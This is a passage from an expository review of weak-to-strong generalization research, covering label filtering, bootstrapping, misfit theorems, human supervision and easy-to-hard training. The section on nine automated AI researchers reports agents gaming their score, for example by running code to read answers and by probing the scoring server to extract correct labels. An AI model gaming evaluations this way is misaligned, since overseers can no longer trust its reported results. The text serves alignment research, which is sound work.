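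The confidence loss has had less impressive results in later experiments. EleutherAI found that it beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance. Their models were in a size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect, so this doesn't contradict the original result. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the method with GPT-2 supervising a model with 14 billion weights. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it lowered PGR from 0.04 to −0.11, leaving the student less accurate than GPT-2. The confidence loss reinforces whichever answer the student already favours, even when that answer is wrong.

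For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping. Students did well when they were only a little larger than their supervisors, so the team replaced one large jump in model size with three smaller ones through two intermediate models, with 50,000 fresh puzzles for each jump. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In early trials, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. The researchers think this makes sense because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between the models widened, so smaller jumps had no advantage.

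Generative fine-tuning did help with reward modelling. Before training on any weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses, good and bad, with no indication of which ones people had preferred. This was meant to familiarise the student with the material so that it would have less to learn from the weak labels. The extra step also improved the model trained on ground truth, so the team included it when measuring the strong ceiling. PGR still rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and it reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the team used ground truth to choose the best point to stop training. Some of the responses may have come from people or from stronger models, so the student could have seen examples of better work than its supervisor could recognise.

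The team also tried about ten other techniques, including several standard ways to discourage overfitting, but most brought no consistent improvement. One technique, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, helped when the labels were very poor (around 60% accurate) but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Choosing which labels to trust

A supervisor's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which of its labels are right, and its internal state may be a better one. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small neural network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer was correct. The network's input is the supervisor's final hidden state, the list of numbers the supervisor computes just before it produces its last token. They then had the supervisor answer new questions and trained the student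 on only the answers the network rated most trustworthy.

The experiments tested the method on multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. On multiple choice, students did as well as students trained on ground truth in five of the eight supervisor-student pairings, and significantly better in another. In mathematics, students achieved 89% to 92% of the improvement that training on ground truth would have given them. But plain fine-tuning on unfiltered weak labels achieved 73% to 85%, so the filter's contribution was modest.

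The most striking results are from chess, where the supervisor, with 0.6 billion weights, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. A 14-billion-weight student trained on the supervisor's most trusted answers solved 44.1%, while the same model trained on an equal number of correct solutions solved 39.9%. The weak labels did better partly because the "correct" solutions were sometimes not the best. When the supervisor's trusted move differed from the official solution, Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher, but fewer than 5% of the trusted moves differed.

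To separate the effect of choosing puzzles from the effect of the labels, the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that students of four sizes then solved.

| Training data | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
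| Trusted puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Unfiltered puzzles, official moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, official moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

For the largest student, switching to the trusted puzzles improved results by about four to six points, whichever moves it trained on. With the trusted puzzles, the source of the moves made almost no difference. Most of the advantage over ground truth therefore came from a better choice of puzzles. The trusted puzzles tended to be easier, but that doesn't fully explain the advantage, because random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones.

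Uzunoğlu and colleagues also revived bootstrapping, using each trained student as the supervisor for the next. The 14-billion-weight model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without the trust filter, the chain reached only 39.1%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model improving itself step by step beyond its original supervisor, but it still relied on correct answers, because the team trained the trust network on labelled puzzles from the same collection as the unlabelled ones.

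The method doesn't always succeed. With a different family of models, OLMo2, a 13-billion-weight student solved 41.5% of the puzzles when trained on trusted moves, compared with 54.5% when trained on official ones. A trust network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other sets but was less reliable on a different kind of task.

Lang and colleagues also select among labels, but based on how likely the student is to be right, not the supervisor. They have the student, the strong model, answer questions from a dataset with known answers, and train it to predict which ones it will get right. On new questions, if the student predicts at least an 80% chance that its answer is right, it trains on that answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

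With a supervisor of 1.8 billion weights and a student of 14 billion, this raised PGR from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading. Without the step in which the student relies on its own answers, the gain on CosmosQA disappeared. The method held up better than the confidence loss when GPT-2 was the supervisor, but PGR on BoolQ was only 0.15. The improvement also depends on the student being more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which is hardest to check on questions that nobody else can answer.

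### Nine AI researchers and a production trial

AI systems have also searched for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a project at Anthropic in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The supervisor had 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, then devised methods, ran experiments and shared its findings on a common forum. The agents could send a student's predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the student's PGR.

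Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. After another five days, the agents reached 0.97, with 800 hours of work in total and at a cost of about $18,000. This shows that the agents found something the earlier methods had missed, but the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers were adjusting known techniques, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours.

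The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the supervisor. On coding tasks, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs and read off the result. Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing their prediction on a single test question and resubmitting. If PGR rose, the new prediction was right. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of this, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, says the team detected these entries and disqualified them.

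Even with them disqualified, an agent with unlimited scoring can try many variations and keep whichever one happens to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods and so is unsuitable for a final measurement. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly trained students from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably too high, though the published results don't show by how much.

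A better test is to try the finished methods on other tasks. The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but backfired on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much worse for code. These results are good evidence that the best method's success did not depend only on a quirk of the chat data, although the researchers adjusted its settings for each new task.

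Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training systems and data about which responses people found helpful. This was the agents' most effective method according to the short account, but according to the full account it was another leading method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. So nobody has reported a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

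The method starts by asking the strong base model which of two responses is better, using several wordings and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor's label is for each pair and combines that estimate with the base model's preference to calculate the probability that the label is right. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions help to correct the labels for two further rounds. On Sonnet 4, this improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they asked for those preferences too simply, having the model answer with a single letter and no reasoning. One trial can't settle whether they are right, but it shows that a large gain on small models may not carry over to a much larger one.

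### What a high PGR measures

The best recent figures all relied on ground truth. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used questions with known answers to train their trust network, and Lang and colleagues used them to teach the student when to rely on itself. Anthropic's agents chose their methods by repeatedly checking a score based on correct labels. Even the original study compared its methods with ground truth many times during development, although the team held back its largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. PGR can't be calculated without correct answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks probably make methods for training without correct labels look too good, and that where correct labels don't exist, a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

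A method can also reach the strong ceiling on data like its training data and fall short on other data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares reward models trained on weak labels with others trained on correct ones. The best weak-to-strong method about matched its strong ceiling on data like its training data. On a different kind of preference data, it was on average 5.45 percentage points behind a model trained on correct labels for that data. Some of this gap comes from the change in data, since a model trained on correct labels from the original data would also do worse on the new kind.

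PGR also depends on how well the student performs before training. In *Trust Functions*, the 0.6-billion-weight supervisor answered 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The 14-billion-weight student scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels, and 87.0% after training on correct labels. That gives a PGR of 0.97, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without learning anything from the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's initial score. By that measure, the weak labels produced 87% of the gain that correct labels did.

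A student can have a PGR above 1 without going beyond what the strong model could do. The strong ceiling is the result of one way of training on correct labels, so it can fall short of everything the strong model knows, and a better way of training can exceed it. On chess, the 14-billion-weight student reached a PGR of about 1.13 when it trained on the trusted weak labels. The same model also beat the ceiling when it trained on official solutions to the trusted puzzles, so the ceiling had been low because of the choice of training puzzles.

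On many of these tasks, the correct labels also come from people. A student with a PGR of 1 on reward modelling would predict human preferences as well as a model trained directly on those preferences. Even a score of 100% would only mean that it agreed with the human raters every time.

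## Do these methods create ability or only bring it out?

Burns and colleagues argue that weak labels bring out ability the student model already has. For example, a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. If this reading is right, weak labels can't take a student beyond what it learned in earlier training. Weak-to-strong methods have a better chance of lifting the human-data ceiling if weak labels can also create ability.

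### What five examples can bring out

In five-shot prompting, a model receives five solved examples and then a new question. Its weights don't change, and five examples are far too few to teach a subject such as science, so a model that does well must largely have had the ability already. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of their language tasks. Most models did badly, but on many tasks the largest models performed about as well as they had after fine-tuning on correct labels.

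The team then had weak supervisors label the five examples. The supervisors' mistakes lowered accuracy compared with correct labels. But for the largest students, prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on a full training set of weak labels. Only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. If five weak labels achieve as much as a full training set, the full set probably taught the model little.

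This is the study's best evidence for elicitation, but it applies only to the largest models. Smaller models did much better after fine-tuning than with a prompt. Fine-tuning may have given them a new ability, or it may have been a better way to bring out one they already had.

Another experiment used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's last layer by a weight and adds up the results. The model itself stays frozen, so the probe can use only information that is already there in a simple form. On some of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for models fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's last layer.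 This probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student trained on the weak labels alone.

Elicitation would explain these results if the model had already stored the relevant knowledge in a form too complicated for a linear probe to find. But the experiment doesn't show that the model had all of this knowledge before fine-tuning, so part of the improvement could come from new knowledge it gained during fine-tuning.

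Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with rating limits between 800 and 1300, and then tested them on puzzles of every level. The ratings come from Lichess and are based on how human players fare against each puzzle. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did no better than before the training, and some did slightly worse. Wrong labels can't explain this, because the training solutions were correct. The training did not create skill at hard puzzles. Either the models had no latent skill at them, or the easy puzzles failed to bring it out.

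### Human answers in the pretraining data

If students mostly draw on abilities they already have, it matters how they acquired them. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. A student that corrects its supervisor on such a question may be drawing on what a better-informed person wrote. The researchers call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their results too optimistic. A superhuman model's most valuable abilities would be ones no person had demonstrated in its training text, and those may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which would weaken the five-shot evidence.

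Leakage is an even bigger problem for the claim that these methods lift the human-data ceiling, because an ability learned from other people's answers doesn't go beyond human data.

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images to see whether weak labels could bring out an ability that the student had not learned from human answers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without any labels for what they show. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes. The team froze the DINO models, trained a linear classifier on top of each using AlexNet's labels, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000 pictures.

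AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on the ResNet-50 network scored 60.7% against a strong ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. A student built on a vision transformer, a more recent design, scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. It improved more in absolute terms, but its PGR was only 0.42 because its ceiling was so much higher.

Leakage of human answers can't explain these gains. Because the DINO models stayed frozen, they must already have contained the features that distinguish one kind of picture from another, and training on the weak labels only had to attach names to the right combinations of features. The experiment is good evidence that weak supervision can bring out abilities a model acquired without imitating people's answers. It is weaker evidence about exceeding human ability, because people also supplied ImageNet's correct labels and the better student still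 misclassified more than a third of the images.

### Losing the errors a student can't express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse students much like those in the image experiment. Each has a pretrained representation, which stays fixed, and a simple final layer that trains on the weak labels. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's answers and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's after training. Under certain conditions, they prove that

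$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The more the trained student still disagrees with its supervisor, the larger its guaranteed improvement.

Suppose there are two questions, and the correct answers are 5 and 0, which we can plot as the point (5, 0). The supervisor answers 4 and 3, or (4, 3). The student's representation lets it give any answer to the first question but only 0 to the second, so its answers always lie on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the supervisor's answers is (4, 0).

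The supervisor's total squared error is (5 − 4)² + (0 − 3)² = 10. The student's is 1, and the difference, 9, equals the misfit. The student copied the supervisor's mistake on the first question but not the one on the second, because it could express only the first. Its improvement therefore depended on which errors its earlier training had left it unable to make.

The proof requires that the student can express the true function and that training finds the closest possible fit to the supervisor's answers. It also requires the functions the student can express to form a convex set, meaning that if the student can express two functions, it can express any weighted average of them. A linear final layer meets this last condition.

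The argument then uses a triangle with corners at the supervisor, the student and the truth. If the angle at the student's corner were less than 90 degrees, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that this move is possible. But the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can get, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

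If the student can't express the truth, a large misfit may come with a larger error. A student confined to the vertical axis would end up at (0, 3). Its misfit is 16, larger than before, but its error is 34, more than three times the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for students that can express something close to the truth and train on a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the data grows, but halving the terms that depend on data takes about sixteen times as many examples. In their experiments on artificial and real data, students' gains closely matched the misfit.

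In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes a form of cross-entropy, so the theorem also covers classification. They point out that in practice the functions a strong model can express often don't form a convex set. For that case, they study students that blend several strong models, and their bound has an extra error term that shrinks toward zero as the number of models grows.

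Charikar and colleagues connect their theorem with elicitation, suggesting that the supervisors whose labels leave the largest misfit are the ones that best elicit knowledge already in strong models. But a model may be able to express the truth without already having that knowledge. Suppose the student on the horizontal axis starts at (0, 0), with an error of 25. Training on the weak labels moves it to (4, 0) and cuts its error to 1. If it starts instead at (4.5, 0), with an error of 0.25, the same training also moves it to (4, 0) but quadruples its error. The weak labels give the first student most of its knowledge and make the second less accurate, yet both end up with nine points less error than their supervisor.

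The theorem also leaves out much of what happens in a large language model. When fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, the model may be able to reproduce almost any mistake its supervisor makes. In the example, a student free to move anywhere on the plane would end up at (4, 3), with no misfit and no gain. For such students, any gain probably comes from limits on their data and training time.

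A cruder limit applies to any student. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 95%, the student's accuracy must lie between 55% and 65%, because it can differ from the supervisor's only on the 5% of questions where they disagree.

### Gains with nothing to bring out

In the simplest setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student can become more accurate than its supervisor even though neither model is pretrained or stronger than the other. Both are linear, use the same features and follow the same training rule. The supervisor trains on noisy labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's answers to fresh inputs. When several solutions fit those answers perfectly, the student takes the one with the smallest weights.

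The improvement depends on the student having fewer examples than there are features, because with at least as many it copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer, it recovers only the part of the supervisor's weights that its examples determine, so it loses some of the supervisor's knowledge and some of its error. On average, it keeps more along directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the other directions, the student loses more error than knowledge. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses both in the same proportion and gains nothing.

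In a second setting, the student has more features than its supervisor, so it is actually the more capable model. It also copies the supervisor exactly if it has more features and more examples than the input has dimensions. Greater capacity alone therefore doesn't produce a gain in these models. The study also cites a language model experiment by Busbridge and colleagues in which more labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student had far more capacity.

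This result weakens the elicitation reading. The linear students had no hidden knowledge and still beat their supervisors, so a student's lead doesn't by itself show that it had any. But the result doesn't undermine the prompting experiment, in which the largest language models did well before any fine-tuning. It also gives little support to the idea that weak labels create ability. In the simplest setting, the student's solution is a reduced version of its supervisor's, so whatever is right in it came from the supervisor. The student filters out noise, much as the low-temperature chess models dropped their players' blunders. The same process might make a human labeller's judgements more reliable, but it couldn't supply knowledge the labeller lacked.

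Oh and colleagues make a better case that these methods create ability. Their student starts from random weights, so it too has no existing ability to bring out, but it can learn to recognise things its supervisor can't. They compare the task to recognising a dog from its face or its tail, where the tail is harder to learn. In their mathematical model, some inputs contain only an easy clue, some only a hard one and some both. The hard clue has a positive and a negative form, which both indicate the same answer.

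The supervisor is linear, so it adds up the evidence. If it counts the positive form of the hard clue towards "dog", it must count the negative form against "dog". On inputs with only hard clues, the supervisor does no better than chance. The student is a small neural network whose units respond only when their total input is positive, so it can develop a separate detector for each form. When an input contains an easy clue and a hard one, the supervisor can label it correctly from the easy clue, and the student can learn from that example what the hard clue means.

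Suppose 40% of inputs contain only easy clues, 40% contain both easy and hard clues, and 20% contain only hard ones. If the supervisor gets every input with an easy clue right and guesses on the rest, with a half chance of being right, it scores 90%. Of the inputs with a hard clue, two-thirds also have an easy clue and are labeled correctly, and half of the rest are labeled correctly by chance, so about 83% of the labels are correct. That is enough for the student to learn what the hard clue means. If it uses the hard clue wherever it appears and the easy clue elsewhere, it scores 100%.

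Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such a student can reach almost zero error while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. Overtraining brings its error back to about the supervisor's level. With less data, the student also memorises irrelevant details, and the number of examples determines whether this harms its accuracy.

Here the student ends up with an ability that neither model had at the start. The extra information comes from the inputs, where the hard clue often appears alongside one the supervisor can recognise. Similarly, if doctors label scans using obvious signs of disease, a model might discover a subtle sign that often accompanies them, and then use it on scans where the doctors see nothing. GPT-2 also learned new facts from the simulated experts' paragraphs, although in that case the text itself contained the correct facts.

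But Oh and colleagues' proof covers a small network on artificial data, and it requires a large share of inputs to contain both clues. If a hard clue never appears with an easy one, the student can't learn about it from the labels. In language models already trained on a great deal of text, this kind of learning is hard to distinguish from elicitation.

### Chains of students

Even if a single round of training mostly brings out ability a model already has, repeating it might take models steadily further. Suppose four models, each larger than the last, have strong ceilings of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The smallest trains on correct labels and scores 60%. Each model then supervises the next, and each student closes half the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling.

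| Model | Strong ceiling | Supervisor's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Third | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Fourth | 90% | 72.5% | 81.25% |

The last student scores more than 21 points higher than the original supervisor. It also scores higher than the 75% it would have reached if it had learned directly from the smallest model and closed half of that gap.

At each step, though, the student's score is the average of its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. The ceilings in this example rise because each model is larger and has had more pretraining, not because of the supervisors' labels. If the third and fourth models had ceilings of 70% like the second, the scores would be 65%, 67.5% and 68.75%, and a longer chain would approach 70% without passing it. The chess bootstrapping and the trust-filtered chain also moved to a larger model at every step, so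 their success doesn't show that repetition alone adds ability.

The chain would have to stop depending on larger models before anyone could say it improved itself. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested a version of this called self-bootstrapping. The experiments used open Qwen-1.5 models and eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, commonsense reasoning and other skills. A strong student first trained on a weaker model's labels and then relabelled the same data. The team trained a second version of the student on the new labels.

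The second version did worse than the first. This is surprising, because the first student had outperformed its supervisor and its labels contained fewer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence and a lack of diversity. The student had got some questions wrong that its supervisor had labelled correctly, and training on its own answers reinforced those mistakes. Its labels were also close to what it already predicted, whereas the weaker model's were more varied. Mixing the two sets of labels worked better than using the student's alone, but not as well as using only the supervisor's.

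The misfit theorem helps explain why a second round adds nothing. The student's own answers, at (4, 0), are already on the horizontal axis, so fitting the student to them again doesn't move it. The theorem doesn't predict the decline that Zhou and colleagues found, and their explanation is plausible but not the only one. Their result is still a reason not to expect a model to keep improving just by training on its own answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes also trains a model on its own attempts, but the scores add outside information.

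Zhou and colleagues had more success when they went back to the weaker model's labels and used a classifier to select the useful ones. They trained the classifier with labels on which supervisor and student agreed as good examples, and the student's labels that differed from the supervisor's as bad ones. They then trained the student on all the weak labels, followed by the selected ones. With the smallest supervisor, this raised PGR from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The method needed no additional correct labels, but it needed a supervisor whose answers differed from the student's.

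## Would the gains survive with humans as the supervisors?

In premise 3, the supervisors are humans instead of the small model used in the experiments. A student model improves on its supervisor by failing to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. But a language model may be unusually good at learning human mistakes, because it was pretrained to predict what people write.

### Learning what a human would say

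Suppose people judge 1,000 answers and get 900 right. A student model trained on their judgements would match 900 of the labels if it learned to report what is true, and all 1,000 if it learned to predict what the human judges would say. Fine-tuning rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours predicting the judges. A student that does this is only as accurate as the people who trained it, however much more it knows.

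Christiano and colleagues raised this worry in 2022 in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of getting a superhuman model to reveal what it knows even under worst-case assumptions. They call the second student a human simulator. Burns and colleagues think their own experiments only partly capture the danger. Future models will probably predict human judgements very well, so naively training them on those judgements might produce human-level answers and leave any superhuman ability latent. By contrast, the students in the experiments had less chance to learn to simulate their supervisors, because they had never trained on the output of small models before.

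The team tested an extreme case in which imitating the weak supervisor was trivial. They added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels by repeating that answer. The weak-to-strong effect nearly disappeared. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which still produced some gain on several tasks.

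This test is harsher than real supervision, where the question doesn't include the human's verdict and the student has to predict it. People are not fully predictable. But a model that could predict its labellers perfectly would be in the same position as the students in this test, so the worry grows as models get better at predicting people.

### Errors a student can reproduce

When a supervisor is only partly predictable, the outcome depends on which of its mistakes the student can copy. Burns and colleagues studied this by training linear classifiers on the numbers that a mid-sized model computes for each SciQ science question. The weak supervisors used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 of these numbers. The students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the numbers the supervisor didn't use. These students did little better than their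 supervisors.

The researchers then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. These flips are unrelated to the content of the questions, so the student can't learn the errors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

A third version combined the two. The team took labels from the supervisor that used 300 numbers, which was about 80% accurate, and added random errors. The students recovered to roughly that supervisor's own accuracy, dropping the random errors but keeping the supervisor's. Human labellers probably make both kinds of mistake, slips of attention as well as misconceptions. If students respond to human mistakes as they did to these, training would remove only the slips.

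Fine-tuned language models are also sensitive to the kind of errors in their training labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model but with the errors in different places. In one set they flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned this easy pattern much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. PGR varied greatly between these sets. A PGR measured with a small model as the supervisor is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a human supervisor, even one with the same error rate.

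The most encouraging evidence that the gains would survive is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. If this also held for human mistakes, the most capable models would be the least limited by their human supervisors. But the trend could easily reverse with human supervisors. Larger models are better at predicting human text, including its mistakes, so they may find human errors easier to fit than small models' errors. Human text also includes experts' corrections of those mistakes, which might help a larger model represent the right answer more clearly. Experiments with models as supervisors can't show which effect is stronger.

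### Why a more accurate supervisor can be worse

It might seem that careful experts would at least be better supervisors than small models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this doesn't follow. They analyse students that train only a simple layer on top of a frozen representation, and similar linear learners. For a student that finds the closest fit it can to its supervisor's labels, measured by squared error, they prove that

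$$\text{student's error} = \text{its error with correct labels} + \text{the part of the supervisor's error it can express}$$

Suppose again that a student can give any answer to one question but only 0 to another, and that the correct answers are 5 and 0. One supervisor answers 5 and 3, for a squared error of 9, and another answers 3 and 0, for a squared error of 4. The student answers both questions correctly when trained on the first supervisor's labels, but answers 3 and 0 when trained on the second's. The less accurate supervisor is the better teacher because the student can't reproduce its error.

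So an expert could be more accurate than a small model and still be worse at supervising a large one, if the large model can reproduce the expert's mistakes but not the small model's. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning all of a model's weights, but its conclusion matches that of the experiments with equally accurate labels.

Developers also can't always find the better supervisor by comparing answers. Li and Cai construct a case in which the supervisors' labels and the trained students look the same under two possible truths. A student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 point higher than the supervisor's under one truth and 3 points lower under the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, but some correct labels can. The number needed depends on how much the unlabelled data leaves undetermined, which may be far less than the size of the student's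 representation suggests. But someone has to know the correct labels, and premise 3 is meant to apply to tasks where people often don't know them.

### Supervisors outside their own experience

People who supervise a superhuman model will often judge work unlike anything they learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who is used to one kind of scan and misreads images from a different machine. They simulated the problem by training weak image classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images and having them label versions degraded in 19 ways. They then trained and tested the strong students on the degraded images. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative.

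Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors at once. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on all the examples, while the program adjusts the weight of each supervisor's labels. The most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight, although the program had no information about accuracy. When the data had shifted, RAVEN improved results by 33% to 57% over the best alternative on each kind of task.

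RAVEN works well when unfamiliar data affects some supervisors more than others, and Jeon and colleagues found that supervisors' accuracy does vary much more on such data. A panel of doctors might differ in the same way. But if every supervisor makes the same mistake, the student learns it in the first stage of training, and reweighting the supervisors later can't correct it. The supervisors in this experiment were also models, so the results show that unfamiliar data can eliminate the gain, but not how often this would happen with people.

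### Labelling only what people can judge

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to have people label only questions they can judge reliably and hope that the student applies what it learns to harder ones. Two studies from early 2024 made it look promising.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones. They tested open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on school science, general knowledge and mathematics. In one comparison, the easy questions were at high-school level and the hard ones at college level. In another, the easy problems took two or three steps of arithmetic and the hard ones took six or more. They scored every model on hard questions and calculated the supervision gap recovered:

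$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Unlike PGR, this measure starts from the untrained model's score. Easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. They could work better than hard ones when labels for hard questions cost more or contained more mistakes. On some specialised physics questions, people who have or are studying for doctorates are wrong up to 40% of the time. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. They also saw signs that the benefit may shrink if the difference in difficulty is large enough.

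*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from something close to premise 1. It uses MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. The models were given solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the easy solutions solved 32.2% of a 500-problem test covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% for one fine-tuned on solutions from every level.

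The researchers expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to solve them. They trained a reward model on the easy problems to check each step of a solution as well as the whole, and used it to choose among many attempts at each test problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-weight model reached 52.5%. Such models had already reached between 43% and 46% without a reward model, by taking the most common of 256 answers, so the reward model accounts for only part of the rise. Still, reinforcement learning guided by reward models trained on easy problems worked better than either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on final answers, even when those two methods used problems from all five levels.

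Later results are less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. Their method comes from educational testing. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $\beta$, the probability that the model answers correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

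When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. When ability is 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. The program estimates abilities and difficulties together from the models' answers. Kordi and colleagues then divided each of six datasets into ten groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Models did best on groups next to the one they had trained on. The gain shrank as the distance grew, and some models scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. This resembles Burns and colleagues' experiment in which models trained on easy chess puzzles gained nothing on the hardest ones.

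Human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade, also had little relation to difficulty for the models. This matters for premise 3 because people would choose questions that are easy for people, and those may not be the ones that prepare a model for hard work. The mismatch might also explain some of the earlier success, if questions that people find hard were not especially hard for the models. But it can't explain all of it, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure of difficulty. The studies also differ in that Kordi and colleagues mainly fine-tuned models that had already learned to follow instructions, which leaves less for further training to bring out. Their training groups could also be small, since a tenth of the science dataset is only 117 questions.

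The training method probably matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about small graphs, with at most 14 points and connections in total. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on larger graphs, and reinforcement learning worked best, though accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can get further with a reward signal than by copying solutions.

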